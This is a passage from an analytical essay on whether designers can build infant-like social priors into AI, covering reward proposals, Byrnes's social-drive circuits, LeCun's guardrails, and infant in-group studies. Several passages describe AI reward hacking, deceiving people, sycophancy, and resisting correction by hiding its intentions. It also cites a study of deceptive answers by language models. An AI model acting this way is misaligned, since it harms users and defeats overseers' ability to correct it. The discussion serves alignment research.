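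Silver and Sutton's complaint about human ratings is that raters judge an action before seeing its results. An expert can call a cake recipe good, but the person who eats the cake knows whether it was. They would rather use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's resting heart rate. Since no single signal would produce a system that people could steer, they suggest a neural network that combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

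reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate,

with the user's satisfaction gradually adjusting the weights. They argue that this could make AI safer. If a system told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

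So even here, people choose the aim. The weights come from experience, but Silver and Sutton decided that user satisfaction should set them.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the proposed rewards would produce something like a callous sociopath. A system rewarded for the user's step count could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the system a reason to manipulate or coerce the person giving the feedback. Adjusting the reward's weights doesn't help, he argues, if every possible setting rewards something dangerous.

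Like Hume, Byrnes thinks facts alone don't motivate anyone, so he doubts that watching people would make such a system care about them. Most people have an inborn wish to fit in, so seeing what others do affects them more directly. Language models differ from both because pretraining turns what a model observes into what it does. Byrnes therefore accepts, with caveats, that the apparent niceness of current language models is some evidence that they really are nice.

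The main disagreement is over whether people could correct a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton expect to fix mistakes by trial and error, as engineers do now. Byrnes thinks this will work until a system plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions. He is right that Silver and Sutton haven't described a reward that would be safe for such a system to maximise. His claim that every setting of the weights would be dangerous is less well supported, because he has to guess at details their proposal leaves out.

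Developers may also combine the two kinds of training, starting with human text and then adding a lot of experience. The formula for feedback training gives a rough idea of what could happen to the values from the text. Say a pretrained model is 1,000 times as likely to do a task honestly as to cheat, and cheating earns one more point of reward. After training with strength β, the odds of cheating are

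e^β / 1,000.

The model cheats about 13% of the time when β is 5 and about 96% of the time when β is 10. A strong prior from human text can therefore keep the model mostly honest under moderate training but not under heavier training, unless the reward itself penalizes cheating.

Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because something in the human brain makes kindness and fitting in feel worthwhile to most people. He has been trying to work out what it is, and says nobody knows yet.

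## Building social drives into an AI's reward

Byrnes's best guess is that people become kind largely because of two inborn rewards. One makes it pleasant to think that somebody we like is happy, and the other to think that they are happy with us. He has proposed a mechanism for both in the human brain, and in 2026 he spent four months working on how programmers might give an AI something similar. His is the most developed proposal for engineering a social prior, but it wouldn't copy the preference in premise (1), because a liking for helpers would have to develop from the two rewards.

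### A brain that contains its own teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out nearly empty, like a neural network with random weights. Over a lifetime it builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the reflexes and innate drives that the genes specify directly. One such drive makes food rewarding to a hungry animal. The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem roughly the way a reward function trains an AI.

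The steering subsystem also has crude senses of its own. Marblestone, in Asterisk, describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A detector like this can make a child jump at a scuttling spider, but it will also make her jump at a centipede and will miss a venomous spider that sits still.

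Most of what people care about has no such telltale shape. Suppose a boy hears from his cousin that the football coach thinks he is lazy, and immediately feels ashamed. The unpleasantness comes from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a coach, football or laziness. Turner's argument that genes can't reach learned concepts rests on this difficulty. Byrnes calls it a symbol grounding problem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, but he thinks evolution produced a way around it.

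### Thought assessors

He thinks a large set of small learned predictors, called thought assessors, can get around it. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* puts their number at perhaps hundreds or thousands. Each learns to use the learning subsystem's current activity to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as fear, goosebumps or crying.

In a simple version, an assessor adds up a weight for each active concept. Whenever the real signal differs from its prediction, it changes the weights of the active concepts by

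change in weight = learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal).

A fear drive that starts as a response to a crude moving shape can come to respond to a sentence. Suppose the assessor for fear has a learning rate of 0.5. When a girl's first spider frightens her (signal 1), the weight of "spider" rises from 0 to 0.5. The second spider raises it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Then her brother tells her that there is a spider on her back. Her brainstem has detected nothing, but the concept "spider" is active, so the assessor predicts fear at nearly full strength and the steering subsystem acts on the prediction.

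The steering subsystem can also control when an assessor learns. Byrnes suggests that goslings imprint this way. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector for mother-like objects trains an assessor on whatever the gosling is looking at. Then the training stops permanently, and the gosling follows whatever the assessor has learned to recognise.

### How a drive for approval might work

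Approval is a harder case because nobody is born with a detector for being admired. The steering subsystem would first need some sign of what another person feels.

One source of social drives might be the overlap between concepts. A boy who has been punched in the stomach has an assessor that predicts when to cringe. "Punch" and "me" were both active when he was hit, so each has a weight of 0.5. When he sees another boy punched, "punch" and "him" are active, and the assessor predicts half a cringe. He hasn't been hit, so this prediction counts as an error. If the assessor goes on learning from both kinds of punch, the weights settle at 1/3 for "punch", 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "him". These add up to 1 when he is punched and 0 when the other boy is, so the assessor becomes more accurate but the boy stops cringing when he sees someone else punched.

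In Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, he proposes that the brain avoids this by controlling attention. If a girl shows her grandfather a drawing, it would go like this:

1. An innate detector responds to his face or voice and switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her concepts of feelings are then free to settle on whatever fits the rest of what is in her mind, which is her grandfather. He is beaming, so the concept of pleasure becomes active.
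3. An assessor has learned from her own life that this concept goes with actual pleasure, so it predicts pleasure. It learns only while she is attending to her own body, and her grandfather's feelings therefore can't untrain it.
4. The prediction reaches the steering subsystem while the signal from step 1 is on, which marks the pleasure as somebody else's. If the steering subsystem has classed him as a friend, it issues a reward.

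Byrnes draws this as a circuit. As a rough formula,

reward = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure,

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Say the girl's grandfather counts as 1, the moment matters to her at 0.8, and he seems pleased at 0.5. Her reward is 0.4. If a boy she dislikes (−0.5) is equally pleased at an equally important moment, her reward is −0.2, and she would rather see him miserable. The same circuit produces compassion and spite.

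It also produces a wish for approval, without needing any extra parts. The innate detectors respond especially strongly to eye contact and to someone trying to get her attention, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So she gets much of her reward when people are pleased with her in particular, and she learns to seek that. The assessors extend the wish to people who aren't in the room. Eventually she may care what an imaginary person would think of her, which is how Byrnes explains pride and sticking to one's principles in private.

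A baby with this circuit might enjoy the Climber's apparent success in the hill paradigm and come to like the block associated with it, without needing an innate idea of helping. The newborn results fit this account less well, because five-day-olds have had hardly any time to train assessors and the balls they watched had no faces. If newborns do prefer helping, either an innate detector responds to that kind of movement or Byrnes's account is incomplete.

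### How much of the neuroscience is established

There is good evidence that the hypothalamus contains circuits for social motives, at least in rodents. Marblestone cites research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory found other neurons that help control mating. The brainstem also has quick visual detectors, although Byrnes isn't sure which part does the detecting.

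The claim that the cortex starts out nearly empty is much more controversial. Defenders of a moral core think babies have unlearned concepts of agents and goals, which would give the steering subsystem something to connect to from the start.

Thought assessors are a hypothesis about what certain known cells do. Byrnes thinks most are in the striatum and nearby areas, and he considers this part of his account rock-solid. He is less confident about how people momentarily read each other's feelings, and he describes his specific circuits for compassion and approval as "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the "thinking about a person" signal would be. The compassion circuit could explain why rats free a trapped companion they are friendly with, but he points out that they may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

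The theory predicts, for example, that people who are hard to excite will barely react to a stranger across the street but will still react to eye contact, so they should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this. In May 2026 he posted a third version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, as a preprint. In the abstract, he still promises only to "sketch an answer". Marblestone thinks proper tests would need large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

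### What Byrnes would put in the machine

Byrnes gives his present view in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that someone has built a callous AI that learns and plans the way the brain does, and that its programmers ask him what reward function to write. He would give it the reward for other people's pleasure, which he calls Sympathy Reward, and the one for their approval, Approval Reward. He would probably leave out spite by making the friendship setting always positive.

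The code would need three things. First, it would need a way to find and label the AI's concepts of human emotions. The AI might have similar emotions itself and learn the concepts from those, as a child does, or it might learn them by watching a lot of YouTube, and its programmers would then look for them inside it. Byrnes leans towards having programmers search for them. Second, the AI would need detectors for faces and voices, so that it thinks about people when it meets them. Existing software can do most of this detection. Third, the AI would need experience of people, including conversations in which they could approve or disapprove of what it did. Its designers could choose whose approval counted.

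Byrnes objects that an AI may satisfy Silver and Sutton's rewards in unintended ways, but this objection also applies to his own. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that planning and reinforcement learning turn even "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". With Sympathy Reward alone, an AI would want only to maximise people's pleasure, and might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip.

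Approval Reward is supposed to prevent that. Someone who takes pride in being considerate doesn't drug her guests to make the party a success, even if she is sure they would enjoy it. Imagining what they would think of her is unpleasant before she has done anything. The reward responds to what she thinks about her own plan, so a plan can feel bad even if it would make people very happy.

Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He tries hard to be honest, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, which a superintelligent machine might never have to worry about. On reflection, he thinks his honesty comes mainly from pride, because he hardly minds annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that motives like this can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

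### Pride in being honest

Byrnes describes two ways to develop such pride. Bob may become a proud wine expert because the people he admires are wine experts. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being the sort of person he admires.

He thinks the first way is risky for an AI. An AI rewarded when a particular person approves will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since people react immediately to how it seems. The sycophancy of language models trained on human ratings suggests he is right to worry.

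So Byrnes prefers the second approach, in which designers would give the AI a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. The AI would then come to admire people who work things out and share what they find, and would take pride in doing the same. Byrnes admits that this resembles his own temperament, and that nobody would invent such a roundabout method without the human example. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is his favourite for now because he thinks the others are worse.

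He lists several unsolved problems. There should be a range in which Sympathy Reward is strong enough to have an effect without overriding everything else, but nobody knows where it is. It is also unclear who or what the AI would care about. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

A deeper problem is when to stop training the assessors. Suppose people label the AI's actions as honest or dishonest, and an assessor learns from the labels. If the labelling never stops, the AI will eventually do things that people can't judge, and the assessor will learn from people's mistakes. If the labelling stops, the AI will keep learning about the world, its concepts will shift, and the old labels may end up attached to something other than honesty. A commenter on *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human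 social instincts* also warned that assessors have to keep up with changing concepts or slowly become less accurate. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but would mostly keep updating the assessors, since that is what happens in people.

He has a list of parts and some reasons to expect them to work together, but no reward function that anyone could run. He next plans to find out how differences in the strength of innate drives produce different personalities, because some people's social instincts lead to honesty and others' to bullying.

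### Hinton's mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal of this kind at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that trying to keep a superintelligent AI submissive would fail because the AI would find ways around any control. Instead, he wanted developers to build in something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that an AI mother wouldn't want to remove her own instinct because she wouldn't want her baby to die.

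The second argument is good. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, and a machine that cared about people would have the same reason not to change its motives. But this is an argument for getting the instinct right before the machine becomes powerful, and Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to do that technically.

The comparison to a mother and baby is also looser than it sounds. A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Many adults would object to being looked after on those terms, and unlike babies, they wouldn't outgrow the arrangement.

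The philosopher Paul Thagard has objected that caring depends on a body. A human mother's attachment involves hormones such as oxytocin, a racing heart and relief when her baby stops crying. A computer has none of these, so "empathy" may be only a label for one of its internal variables.

A defender could reply that safety depends on what the system does, not on whether it feels anything, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling cold. That answers the claim that a machine must feel in order to behave well, but Thagard's point is still a problem for Byrnes. In Byrnes's circuit, the girl can recognise her grandfather's pleasure only because an assessor has learned from her own, so an AI with no feelings would have nothing to train that assessor on. Having programmers find and label the concepts might avoid this, but Byrnes says he still has to work out whether his favoured route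 to honesty needs an AI with human-like emotions. He also worries that leaving out an emotion such as spite could stop the AI from recognising it in others.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, objective-driven AI. LeCun would build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to hardwired guardrails. He said the most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts.

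He had published the architecture in 2022. A system predicts the states s that would follow from each possible plan, and picks the plan with the lowest total cost. The cost of a state is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which designers write and training can't change. The TCⱼ are learned and estimate future intrinsic costs, and the uᵢ and vⱼ are weights. This is quite similar to Byrnes's picture of a fixed steering subsystem and learned predictors.

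Submission and empathy would be intrinsic costs, so someone has to write them. For example, a robot nurse might have an empathy cost equal to the pain it expects to see in its patient's face, plus a small cost for effort. Treating the patient would total 0.5, with 0.3 for the remaining pain and 0.2 for effort. Sedating her would total 0.1, all for effort. The robot would choose to leave the room, which totals only 0.05 because it would see no pain and leaving takes little effort.

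Penalizing it for leaving would make it sedate her, and penalizing sedation might make it cover her face. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix such problems gradually, much as they made jet engines safe. That approach is reasonable for a robot that can't conceal its mistakes. For more capable systems, Byrnes's doubts about correcting Silver and Sutton's rewards by trial and error also apply to LeCun's approach. Byrnes has published a separate critique of LeCun's proposal.

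| Proposal | What designers would build | How far it is specified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | Rewards for other people's pleasure and approval, connected to learned concepts by thought assessors | Circuit diagrams and a list of parts, without code or settings |
| Hinton | An AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby | A comparison, without a mechanism |
| LeCun | Fixed costs for submission and empathy, which a planner has to minimise | An architecture and a formula, without definitions of the two costs |

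### An agent whose caregiver leaves

Some researchers have built and tested much smaller parts of such a system. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied how, after a caregiver leaves, a learner could keep the values the caregiver taught it. Their learner is a red arrow on a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles. It has 20 steps per episode, and each move forward reduces its reward by 0.045. Whenever it reaches the green square, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4, and the grid is rearranged.

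With the caregiver present, a trip to a square four moves away earns a reward of 0.40 minus a movement penalty of 0.18, for a net gain of 0.22. After the caregiver leaves at 6,000 episodes, only the penalty remains, so the learner does better by staying where it is. An ordinary reinforcement learner unlearned the task, and its performance rapidly fell to zero.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore gave the learner a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for any action in any situation. When the caregiver was absent, this network supplied the reward:

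U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ.

Here Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ, and P is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 if not. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent could also keep learning from its internal reward alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five. It did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. It did not differ significantly from a copy that still received the caregiver's real rewards, although ten runs of each may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

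In another experiment, a boulder kept a second, green player from reaching the square. The caregiver rewarded the red learner whenever the green player got there, so the learner had to carry the boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the learner with an internal reward kept helping on new grids, while the one without it stopped. This is about as close as the experiments come to the Helper from the hill paradigm.

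The method failed when the second network was trained on only a twelfth of the data. The network gave inconsistent rewards, and the learner found loops that scored well without leading to the green square. The learner's internal reward rose while it reached the square less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver might naturally reward the learner for moving the boulder. The learner would then come to value moving boulders, whether or not that helped anyone.

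These are tiny worlds with a single correct goal and a caregiver who never makes a mistake, so they reveal little about how a machine would internalise kindness. But they do show that a system can acquire a helpful goal from social reward and keep pursuing it in new situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did have to build in the learner's sensitivity to the caregiver's reward. That matches the weaker version of premise (2), that people need some unlearned social bias but can learn to value helping.

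Their learner also faces Byrnes's problem of when to stop training. Once the caregiver has gone, nobody can correct the internal reward, and further practice only makes the learner better at pursuing whatever errors that reward contains.

### Self-other overlap

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and others more similarly. Their inspiration was empathy research, which has found that some brain areas respond both to one's own pain and to another person's.

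They gave a language model pairs of prompts that were nearly identical, except that one was about the model and the other was about someone else. They then fine-tuned it to reduce

loss = average of (a_self − a_other)²,

where a_self and a_other are the internal activity that the two prompts produce. Nothing in this formula mentions honesty.

The 2024 paper tested the fine-tuning with a story in which a man called Bob plans to steal something from a house. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and the model gains if Bob takes the cheap one. Bob asks which room has the expensive object. Fine-tuning reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. The models lost little of their general ability. In later tests with stories about a treasure hunt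 and an escape room, the largest model mostly answered honestly, but the smallest often gave deceptive answers again.

These are large effects for such a simple method, but it isn't clear that they have much to do with empathy. A model that has learned to treat prompts about Bob like prompts about itself may just name the room where it would look, which is the honest answer in this story but requires no concern for Bob. The fine-tuned models could still work out where Bob would look if he had a false belief, so they hadn't completely lost the distinction between themselves and Bob.

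Losing the distinction between self and other completely would be bad for everyone. A nurse who couldn't tell her own hunger from her patient's might respond to his hunger by eating his lunch herself. The two-punches example also suggests that the overlap may not last, since later training that rewards a model for telling people apart could undo it. Byrnes's circuit is meant to avoid both problems by keeping a separate signal for whose feeling it is.

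### Whether any of this applies to language models

Byrnes's proposal isn't aimed at language models, the AI systems most people now use. He thinks they have no steering subsystem, but that imitating people mostly keeps them from being ruthless. In July 2026 he still argued that they depend mostly on imitation, although developers now use much more reinforcement learning.

He argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so developers will either switch to a different kind of AI or change language models until they pursue goals much more single-mindedly. He expects the resulting systems to be ruthless by default in both cases.

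A commenter on Byrnes's February 2026 post objected that a language model with added reinforcement learning might pursue goals that are still human-like, because it started from human text. The commenter suggested that imitation might even supply the social instincts Byrnes is trying to reverse-engineer, which would make his research another example of the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods tend to outperform hand-designed ones. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked what it would take for them to develop new science and technology, as humans did. They would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only reliable test would be success at achieving goals, and that over the centuries selecting ideas this way would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text.

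This argument is plausible for a box that stays sealed for thousands of years, but it is weaker for the next few generations of language models, because developers can keep training them on human text and judgments.

Safe motives may not have to be human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, although this leaves some standard worries unanswered, such as an AI that finds a harmful plan its scruples don't quite forbid. Byrnes would agree that the aim isn't to copy people, since he wants to leave out bloodlust and teenage angst. He starts from human drives because they sometimes produce decent people, which no other design has done. In a comment on his *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he wrote that he hadn't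 meant to suggest that an AI with Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

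## Infants' preference for their own kind as a warning

Byrnes wants to leave spite and bloodlust out of his machine, so he is already choosing among human drives. Designers who modelled an AI on infants would have to choose too. The psychologists who reported that babies like helpers also reported that babies show in-group preference, favouring those who belong to their own group or resemble them. In one of their experiments, babies even preferred a puppet that treated another puppet badly, if the victim disliked the food the baby had chosen.

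Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who ran the first hill experiment with Hamlin, still argue in *Not Noble Savages after all* (Wynn, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) that morality has an innate basis, but they call babies and young children "at best, selective altruists". Before about the age of four, children show little spontaneous kindness to strangers. In many experiments where toddlers help an adult, the adult has played with them beforehand. Without that play, they help about half as much. When children under seven chose how many items they and another child would get, they mostly preferred two for themselves and one for the other child over two each. Many even preferred one for themselves and none for the other child over two each, giving up an item to get more than the other child.

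### Crackers and green beans

Mahajan and Wynn (2012), in *Origins of “Us” versus “Them”*, tested whether babies like those who share their tastes. In one version, each baby chose between graham crackers and green beans, then watched two puppets taste both foods. One puppet liked the baby's choice and disliked the other food, and the second puppet had the opposite tastes. Of 32 babies, 84% then reached for the puppet that agreed with them. If babies reached at random, a split that uneven would occur in about one experiment in 9,000. Another 16 babies met the puppets before choosing a food, and only 44% reached for the puppet that turned out to share their taste. Mahajan and Wynn also found no preference when the similarity was completely arbitrary.

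In 2013 Hamlin, Wynn and two colleagues combined this procedure with the dropped-ball show. After the tasting, one of the two rabbit puppets played with a ball and dropped it. One dog gave the ball back, and another ran off with it. The baby then chose between the dogs.

| Age | Rabbit that dropped the ball | Chose the dog that gave it back | Chose the dog that took it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
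| 9 months | Shared the baby's taste | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 9 months | Had the other taste | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 14 months | Shared the baby's taste | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 14 months | Had the other taste | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

These choices could mean that babies like one dog, dislike the other, or both. So the researchers tested 128 more babies, who chose between one of the dogs and a neutral puppet that had neither helped nor harmed anyone. When the rabbit's taste differed from the baby's, 15 of 16 fourteen-month-olds preferred the thief to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. The nine-month-olds showed no preference in that condition.

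Hamlin suggested that babies may treat the thief as the enemy of their enemy. She adds in the Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* that xenophobia is not inevitable, even if such biases are basic, and that parents and teachers should confront them directly.

### The same standard for both findings

The doubts that small samples and failed replications raise about the helper studies extend to these studies too, because they use the same reaching measure and most come from the same group of researchers. The 2013 team excluded 28 of the 92 fourteen-month-olds it tested in the second experiment, mostly because they fussed or wouldn't choose.

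Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, repeated the food experiment with 44 babies aged 8 to 15 months. Most did not choose the similar puppet on their first try. Twenty saw the puppets before choosing a food. Mahajan and Wynn hadn't found a preference in that version either, so those babies' results are weak evidence against the original finding. The other 24 were in the version that had produced the 84%. If the true rate were 84%, a sample of 24 would show a significant preference more than nine times out of ten, so the original figure is probably too high. The study could easily have missed a weaker preference, as could the small replications of the helper studies.

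Cruz-Khalili and colleagues also had each baby choose several times while they switched the puppets' positions. Of the 20 babies in their first experiment, 15 reached to the same side on at least four of five tries. Random reaching would produce that in 37.5% of babies, or seven or eight of 20. Many babies were apparently choosing a side rather than a puppet. Such a habit better explains a missing preference than a false one, because it pushes the result towards 50% if experimenters vary which puppet is on which side.

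Parents could have caused a false preference, because in the version with the strong result they had seen which food their baby picked. To test this, the researchers told ten parents that their baby had privately chosen crackers, when nobody had offered the baby any food. Only three of the ten babies then reached for the puppet that liked crackers. This result shows no sign of parental influence, but ten babies are far too few to rule it out.

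None of this research includes a newborn study comparable to the one on helping. A nine-month-old has spent its whole life among people who eat the same food, so it could have learned that people who share its tastes are good company.

### Native speakers

The evidence that babies favour speakers of their own language is somewhat better. Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke (2007), in *The native language of social cognition*, showed 24 six-month-olds from English-speaking American families films of two women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. The women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent. Nineteen babies looked longer at the one who had spoken English, and on average the babies spent 61% of their looking time on her. Both women were bilingual, and each spoke English for some babies and Spanish for others, so differences in their looks can't explain the result.

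When the other speaker had a foreign accent instead of speaking a foreign language, 18 of 24 babies looked longer at the native speaker. On average, the babies spent only 56.5% of their looking time on the native speaker, a preference that was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in one direction.

Babies may look longer at someone without liking them, so the researchers also ran an experiment with toys. Ten-month-olds, 16 in Boston and 16 in Paris, watched an English speaker and a French speaker on a screen, each silently holding out an identical soft toy. Real copies then appeared on the table in front of the baby, as if they had come out of the film. Babies in both cities took more toys from the speaker of their own language.

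These are small groups too, but other researchers have found related effects. Soley and Sebastián-Gallés, in *Infants Prefer Tunes Previously Introduced by Speakers of Their Native Language*, report that 32 seven-month-olds listened longer to a tune that a native speaker had introduced. *Infants' Selectively Pay Attention to the Information They Receive* describes babies of 5 and 12 months who looked longer at objects that a native speaker had gazed at. A baby might do this because native speakers are good teachers of what it needs to know, without disliking foreigners. Pun, Ferera and colleagues (2017) point out that the original experiments don't show whether babies like native speakers, dislike foreign ones, or both.

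Babies also seem to have expectations about how groups behave. In 2017 Kyong-sun Jin and Renée Baillargeon showed 17-month-olds a woman who needed help and another who either helped or ignored her. Made-up group names indicated whether the women belonged to the same group. When they did, the babies looked longer if the second woman ignored the first, as though this surprised them. When the women came from different groups, or their groups were unknown, the babies looked equally long at both outcomes. They apparently expected help within a group and regarded it as optional elsewhere. A child could hold this expectation about other people without favouring anyone, and by 17 months could have learned it from experience.

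### What is built in and what is learned

A child of French parents who grows up in Boston with an English-speaking family will learn English and presumably come to favour English speakers. Kinzler and colleagues likewise argue that because children have to learn their native language, experience must shape which people they prefer. Newborns already prefer the sound of their mother's language, but they have been hearing it in the womb. When a person talks directly to them, the language seems not to matter. In the experiment that *Cues for Early Social Skills* describes, newborns responded to someone who looked at them while speaking to them, even in a language their family didn't speak.

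Research on faces separates the built-in part from the learned part more clearly. In 2005 David Kelly and colleagues found that newborns looked equally long at faces from their own and other ethnic groups, but three-month-olds looked longer at faces from their own group. A year later, Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues compared three groups of three-month-olds. White babies in Israel looked longer at white faces, and black babies in Ethiopia looked longer at black faces. Babies from Ethiopian families in Israel, who regularly saw faces of both kinds, showed no preference.

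Babies seem to have no inborn preference for their own race. They may have an unlearned tendency to look at familiar kinds of faces, which produces a preference that resembles prejudice when everyone in the family looks alike. The resemblance may be superficial, because in experiments by Kinzler and Spelke (2011), ten-month-olds took toys equally often from people of their own race and another race. Children did not choose friends by race until they were about five.

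If this is right, an AI given the innate part of in-group preference would have a liking for the familiar, and its designers' choice of training data would determine what was familiar. The AI could then come to favour some people over others, just as the same general liking leads babies in ordinary families to do.

### The argument against copying

Suppose a designer reasons like this:

- A bias that infants have innately belongs in a machine that is to learn human values.
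- Infants innately favour their own kind.
- So a bias towards one's own kind belongs in the machine.

Few designers would accept the conclusion. They could avoid it by denying that in-group preference is innate, and the face studies support that denial. They could also argue that the newborn study of helping provides some evidence, though thin, that a preference for helping is innate, while there is no comparable evidence for in-group preference. But the bias towards familiar things is still a problem, because ordinary experience is enough to turn it into partiality.

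The other option is to copy only the good biases. The designer then needs a standard for telling good from bad, and infants can't provide it because they have both kinds. She might use fairness, or whatever people would agree to on reflection. That standard would then be her reason for building in a preference for helpers, and it would be just as good a reason if babies were indifferent to them.

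This doesn't refute the main argument for engineering priors, which depends on the bias toward helpers being necessary, not on innate biases being good. A designer could, without contradiction, copy the biases a learner needs and leave out the rest. But partiality may be needed too. The child in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, for example, starts with a special attachment to one caregiver. Most people would also want a machine to understand values such as loyalty to friends and love of one's own children.

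Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, offers some reassurance by pointing out that many innate settings are defaults that experience can change. People innately dislike bitter tastes, for example, but can learn to enjoy them. An AI built with in-group preference might similarly unlearn it. Wynn and colleagues think people do this through culture and reasoning. Many adults refuse to judge people by their accents, although they may have done so as babies. But the standard for correcting the bias again comes from outside it, and this account assumes that the learner is willing to be corrected.

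### Can a designer keep one and drop the other?

A designer can give an AI value learner social priors like those of infants, but leave out the partiality toward one's own kind, only if the other priors work without it.

Liberman, Woodward and Kinzler (2017), in *The Origins of Social Categorization*, suggest that the ability to sort people into groups may be separable from the harm such sorting later does. A baby who hears two people speak Hungarian can usefully infer that they may know each other without thinking less of them. On this view, a machine could sort people into groups without being hostile to any of them.

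The 2013 experiment suggests a less convenient possibility. Babies may have a single rule for judging third parties:

liking for the actor = liking for the target × treatment,

where treatment is +1 for helping and −1 for harming. Say a baby likes the rabbit that shares its taste at 0.5. It then likes the dog that returns the ball at 0.5 and the thief at −0.5. If it likes the other rabbit at −0.5, the signs reverse and it prefers the thief. In the hill paradigm, the baby knows nothing against the Climber. If it is mildly friendly to newcomers, the same rule makes it prefer the Helper.

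Babies chose helpers of the similar rabbit about as often as harmers of the dissimilar one. If they also liked helping for its own sake, they should have chosen the helpers more often. In the first experiment, combining both ages, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper of the similar rabbit and 21 of 24 chose the harmer of the dissimilar one. In the second, 44 of 64 made the choice that favoured helping the similar rabbit, and 44 of 64 made the choice that favoured harming the dissimilar one. The nine-month-olds leaned slightly towards helping, with 21 of 32 against 16 of 32, so a separate liking for helpers may exist at that age. The overall results fit the single rule very well, but two separate mechanisms of equal strength could produce the same numbers, and the experiments have not yet been repeated with a large sample.

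If there is only one rule, a designer can't delete the partiality and keep the rest as it was. She has to set how much the machine likes each possible target. Keeping every setting positive, as Byrnes would probably do, removes the spite but not the favouritism. Take a machine that likes its owner at 0.9 and a stranger at 0.1, and sees someone steal from the stranger to give to the owner. Adding the two effects gives

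0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

so the machine approves of the thief. With equal settings, the total would be zero. Only a machine that also counted the theft itself, or the stranger's greater loss, would object.

A designer can choose equal settings, and this is easier in software than in a child, so selection is possible even if the mechanism is shared. But "everyone counts equally" is a moral principle the designer has added, and it is very different from anything these babies appear to follow.

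### "We are" and "They are"

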